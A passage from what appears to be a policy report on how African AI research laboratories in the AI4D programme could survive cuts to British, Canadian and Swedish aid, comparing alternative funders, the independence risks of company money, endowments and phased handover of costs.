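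Cooperation Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), a statement from the country's aid charities, reports that the November 2026 budget left the wider CAD 2.7 billion cut to aid in place. IDRC's promised share of AI4D funding is only about CAD 4 million a year, so IDRC could protect the programme by cutting elsewhere.

IDRC also depends on other donors, who provided CAD 120.3 million, or 41.9 per cent of its income, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). A British cut to AI4D would therefore reduce IDRC's income just as its money from Parliament falls, and it could hardly make up the difference.

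Sweden has cut research aid much more deeply. Usher (2026) reports in *Whittling down a decades-long signature of Swedish aid* that Sida's budget for research cooperation is a quarter of what it was a few years ago. AI4D's website still names Sida as a funder, although Sida's contribution to the first phase has ended. In December 2025, Swedish ministers explained in *Government to phase out development assistance to Zimbabwe, Tanzania, Mozambique, Liberia* (Government of Sweden, 2025) that they were ending aid to the four countries to give priority to Ukraine. Tanzania, home of one of AI4D's first laboratories, is therefore losing Swedish aid and most British country aid at about the same time.

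Sweden remains active in part of the region. The Government of Sweden's *Government overhauls development assistance to Africa, Latin America and Asia* (2026) announces new plans for Kenya, Rwanda, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo up to 2031. The plans have fewer targets than before and emphasise economic growth and accountable institutions. AI research could fit under either heading, but the announcement includes no commitment to fund it.

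In June 2023, Sweden's largest research funder halted about USD 16.6 million of grants for development research, immediately and without warning. *Swedish aid cuts dent decades of work in Global South* reports that this affected applications from around 250 researchers in Sweden and dozens of partners, mostly at African and Asian universities. The teams had not yet won the money, but they had already spent time finding partners and designing projects.

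### Who could pay instead

An announcement of new money may refer to a pledge, which is a promise; an allocation, which sets money aside in a budget; or a payment, which has reached the recipient. These amounts can differ widely. By AI4D's first review, for example, FCDO had paid 12 per cent of the £53 million. The table gives examples of other possible funders.

| Source | Example | Duration | Main conditions | Stage |
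|---|---|---|---|---|
| African governments | Ethiopia: USD 7.7 million for its AI institute | One budget year | Government priorities | Allocated |
| African governments | Ghana: USD 20 million for its AI strategy | Short to medium term | Government priorities | Promised |
| Science councils | USD 12 million across five fields | Up to three years | Partners in at least three African countries | Awards due in May 2027 |
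| Development banks | USD 11 billion for the African Development Fund | One funding round | Projects agreed with governments | Pledged |
| Foundations | Carnegie Corporation: AI scholarships and fellowships | Until September 2028 | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers | Under way |
| Companies | Google.org: USD 1.6 million for Cape Town | No end date announced | One project on medicines | Awarded |

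African governments are the only funders here that could take permanent responsibility for a laboratory, because they already employ its lecturers. At the rate of the founding grant, running the Ghanaian laboratory would cost roughly USD 240,000 a year, little more than 1 per cent of what Ghana has promised for its AI strategy. But the laboratory would have to compete for money with the government's other plans, including its far more expensive computing centre. Many governments also have less room to spend. ICAI warns that several countries losing British aid face rising debt payments and have little access to affordable loans.

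The science councils offer less protection against donor cuts than their African leadership suggests, because IDRC and FCDO are among the main funders of their joint initiative. If both cut their support, AI4D and the councils could lose money at the same time. Karolinska Institutet's *Apply for Seed Grants for Intra-Africa Collaborative Research Projects* (2026) announces another scheme, which links universities in Sweden, South Africa and 19 other African countries. Its grants are open to many subjects and run from March 2027 to July 2028, which is long enough to start a collaboration but too short to complete a doctorate.

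The African Union is not an obvious replacement funder either, because its development agency receives AI4D money for work on AI policy and would itself need a new funder if the programme ended. The Union could still persuade member states to share the cost of a laboratory or an adviser that none of them would pay for alone.

Development banks have far more money. Britain is protecting its contributions to them and has pledged £650 million to the African Development Fund, which serves the continent's poorer countries. However, these banks work mainly through governments. A university would have to persuade its finance ministry to put AI research ahead of needs such as roads or electricity in a request to the bank. Some of the money might also come as a loan. This route suits a national computing centre better than a small policy institute that criticises the government.

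Foundations can act without a vote in parliament and can pay for work that a government would rather not fund. Most of their grants still have an end date, and the money can be limited to a specialised field. A laboratory working on electricity grids, for example, could not use the Gates Foundation's support for African languages.

### Google's money and independence

Google.org's award to the University of Cape Town is larger than either of AI4D's founding grants to a laboratory. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that the university was one of 17 winners from more than 3,000 applicants. Its team will use AI to study how genetic differences among Africans affect how the body processes medicines, starting with drugs for tuberculosis, HIV and malaria. The researchers will release their software, models and data openly, and the award will support training for several students and postdoctoral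 fellows.

Critics of company funding argue that a sponsor can influence research without giving any orders. Researchers who hope for another grant may choose subjects the company likes or soften an awkward result. The danger is greatest when they test the company's products or advise governments on regulating them. Jonathan Shock, who co-leads Cape Town's AI safety hub, also works on the Google.org project. There is no evidence that this has affected the hub's work. But if the hub reported a serious fault in a Google model, Shock would be criticising a company that helps fund his other research.

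Defenders of company funding reply that all funders have interests, including governments that give aid and want diplomatic influence. The Cape Town project studies medicines, so its results are unlikely to embarrass Google, and anyone can check them because the data is open. If a laboratory refuses company money and then closes, it can no longer do independent research.

The reply is convincing for research in which the company has no commercial stake. It is much weaker for AI safety tests and policy advice, because readers cannot see which questions a cautious researcher decided not to ask. A university can reduce the risk by accepting cash instead of credits for the company's computers, writing the right to publish into the contract, and using other funds to pay the people who test the company's models.

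Relying on aid agencies does not fully avoid company influence, because the agencies now work with the same companies. When Britain and Canada launched AI4D's evaluation partnership in October 2025, the UK government published a statement of support from Google.org alongside its own announcement.

### Ways to outlast a grant

Permanent university posts best protect a laboratory when a grant ends. At KNUST in Ghana, five members of the founding team still lead the laboratory after the end of its first grant. They can keep teaching and supervising between grants, although with fewer assistants. To expand the laboratory, the university would also have to hire some of its doctoral graduates as lecturers. Donors cannot create these posts, but they could ask a university to commit to one or two before they renew a grant.

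KNUST's laboratory also has several funders. Germany, Canada, Britain and France have all supported it, and GIZ's *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (2026) still lists it as a partner. Having several funders protects the laboratory if one loses interest, but helps much less if they all cut at once. If four equal funders each reduce their grants by a quarter, a laboratory loses a quarter of its income, just as it would with one funder. Global aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, and the five largest donors, including Germany, Britain and France, all announced reductions. Adding a national government, a foundation or paying customers would spread the risk better than adding another aid agency.

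An endowment is money that an institution invests so that it can spend the returns. If a university can safely spend 4 per cent of its endowment a year, it needs about CAD 8.3 million to replace a grant of CAD 330,000 a year. That is more than eight times the cost of founding the laboratory, which helps to explain why donors with five-year budgets seldom pay for endowments. Universities often use such gifts to support a single professorship. Kelly Chibale, a member of the Google.org project team, holds the Neville Isdell Chair in drug discovery at Cape Town, which bears a donor's name. A similar chair in AI would keep a senior supervisor in place but would not support a whole laboratory.

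Paid services can bring in money sooner. The Global Center on AI Governance, for example, wrote its training toolkit on commission from Google. Laboratories could earn money by training civil servants, testing software or renting out spare computing time. But few customers will pay for a doctoral student's basic research or for advice to a poor country's regulator, and a laboratory that relies heavily on paid services may gradually turn into a consultancy.

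All four approaches take time, so donors would do better to hand over the costs gradually than to stop on a fixed date. In a five-year grant to a laboratory costing CAD 330,000 a year, for instance, the donor could pay everything for two years, after which the university would contribute CAD 110,000 in the third year, CAD 220,000 in the fourth and the full amount in the fifth. If the university missed its first payment, everyone would know two years before the donor's money ran out, in time to find another funder or help the students finish.
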